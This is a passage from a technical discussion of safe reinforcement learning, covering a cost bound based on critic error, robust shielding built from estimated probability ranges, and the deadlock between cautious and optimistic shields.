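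$$\text{budget} + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ_c the discount factor for costs. With a budget of 10 and γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a cost of 12, and an error of 0.1 allows 30. The bound holds throughout training, but nobody knows Δ in a new environment, and it is likely to be largest at the start.

The alternative is to compute long-term safety from a model, as verified shields do, and to learn the missing probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each safety-relevant probability from sampled transitions, then computes a shield that is safe for every value in the ranges. If the ranges have a 95% chance of containing all the true probabilities, the agent stays within its risk limit with at least 95% confidence, during and after training. In the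 paper's experiments, shields built from single best estimates could let the agent exceed the limit.

This guarantee requires a description of the safety-relevant states and enough samples to narrow the ranges. Until the ranges narrow, the shield may be very restrictive. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an action whose risk is between 10% and 30% when the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never gathers the data that might show it to be acceptable, while an optimistic shield permits it even though it may be too risky. Option shielding avoids this deadlock because a risky option keeps some probability of being chosen as long as its estimated safety is above zero, but the agent then learns about the risk by taking the option.
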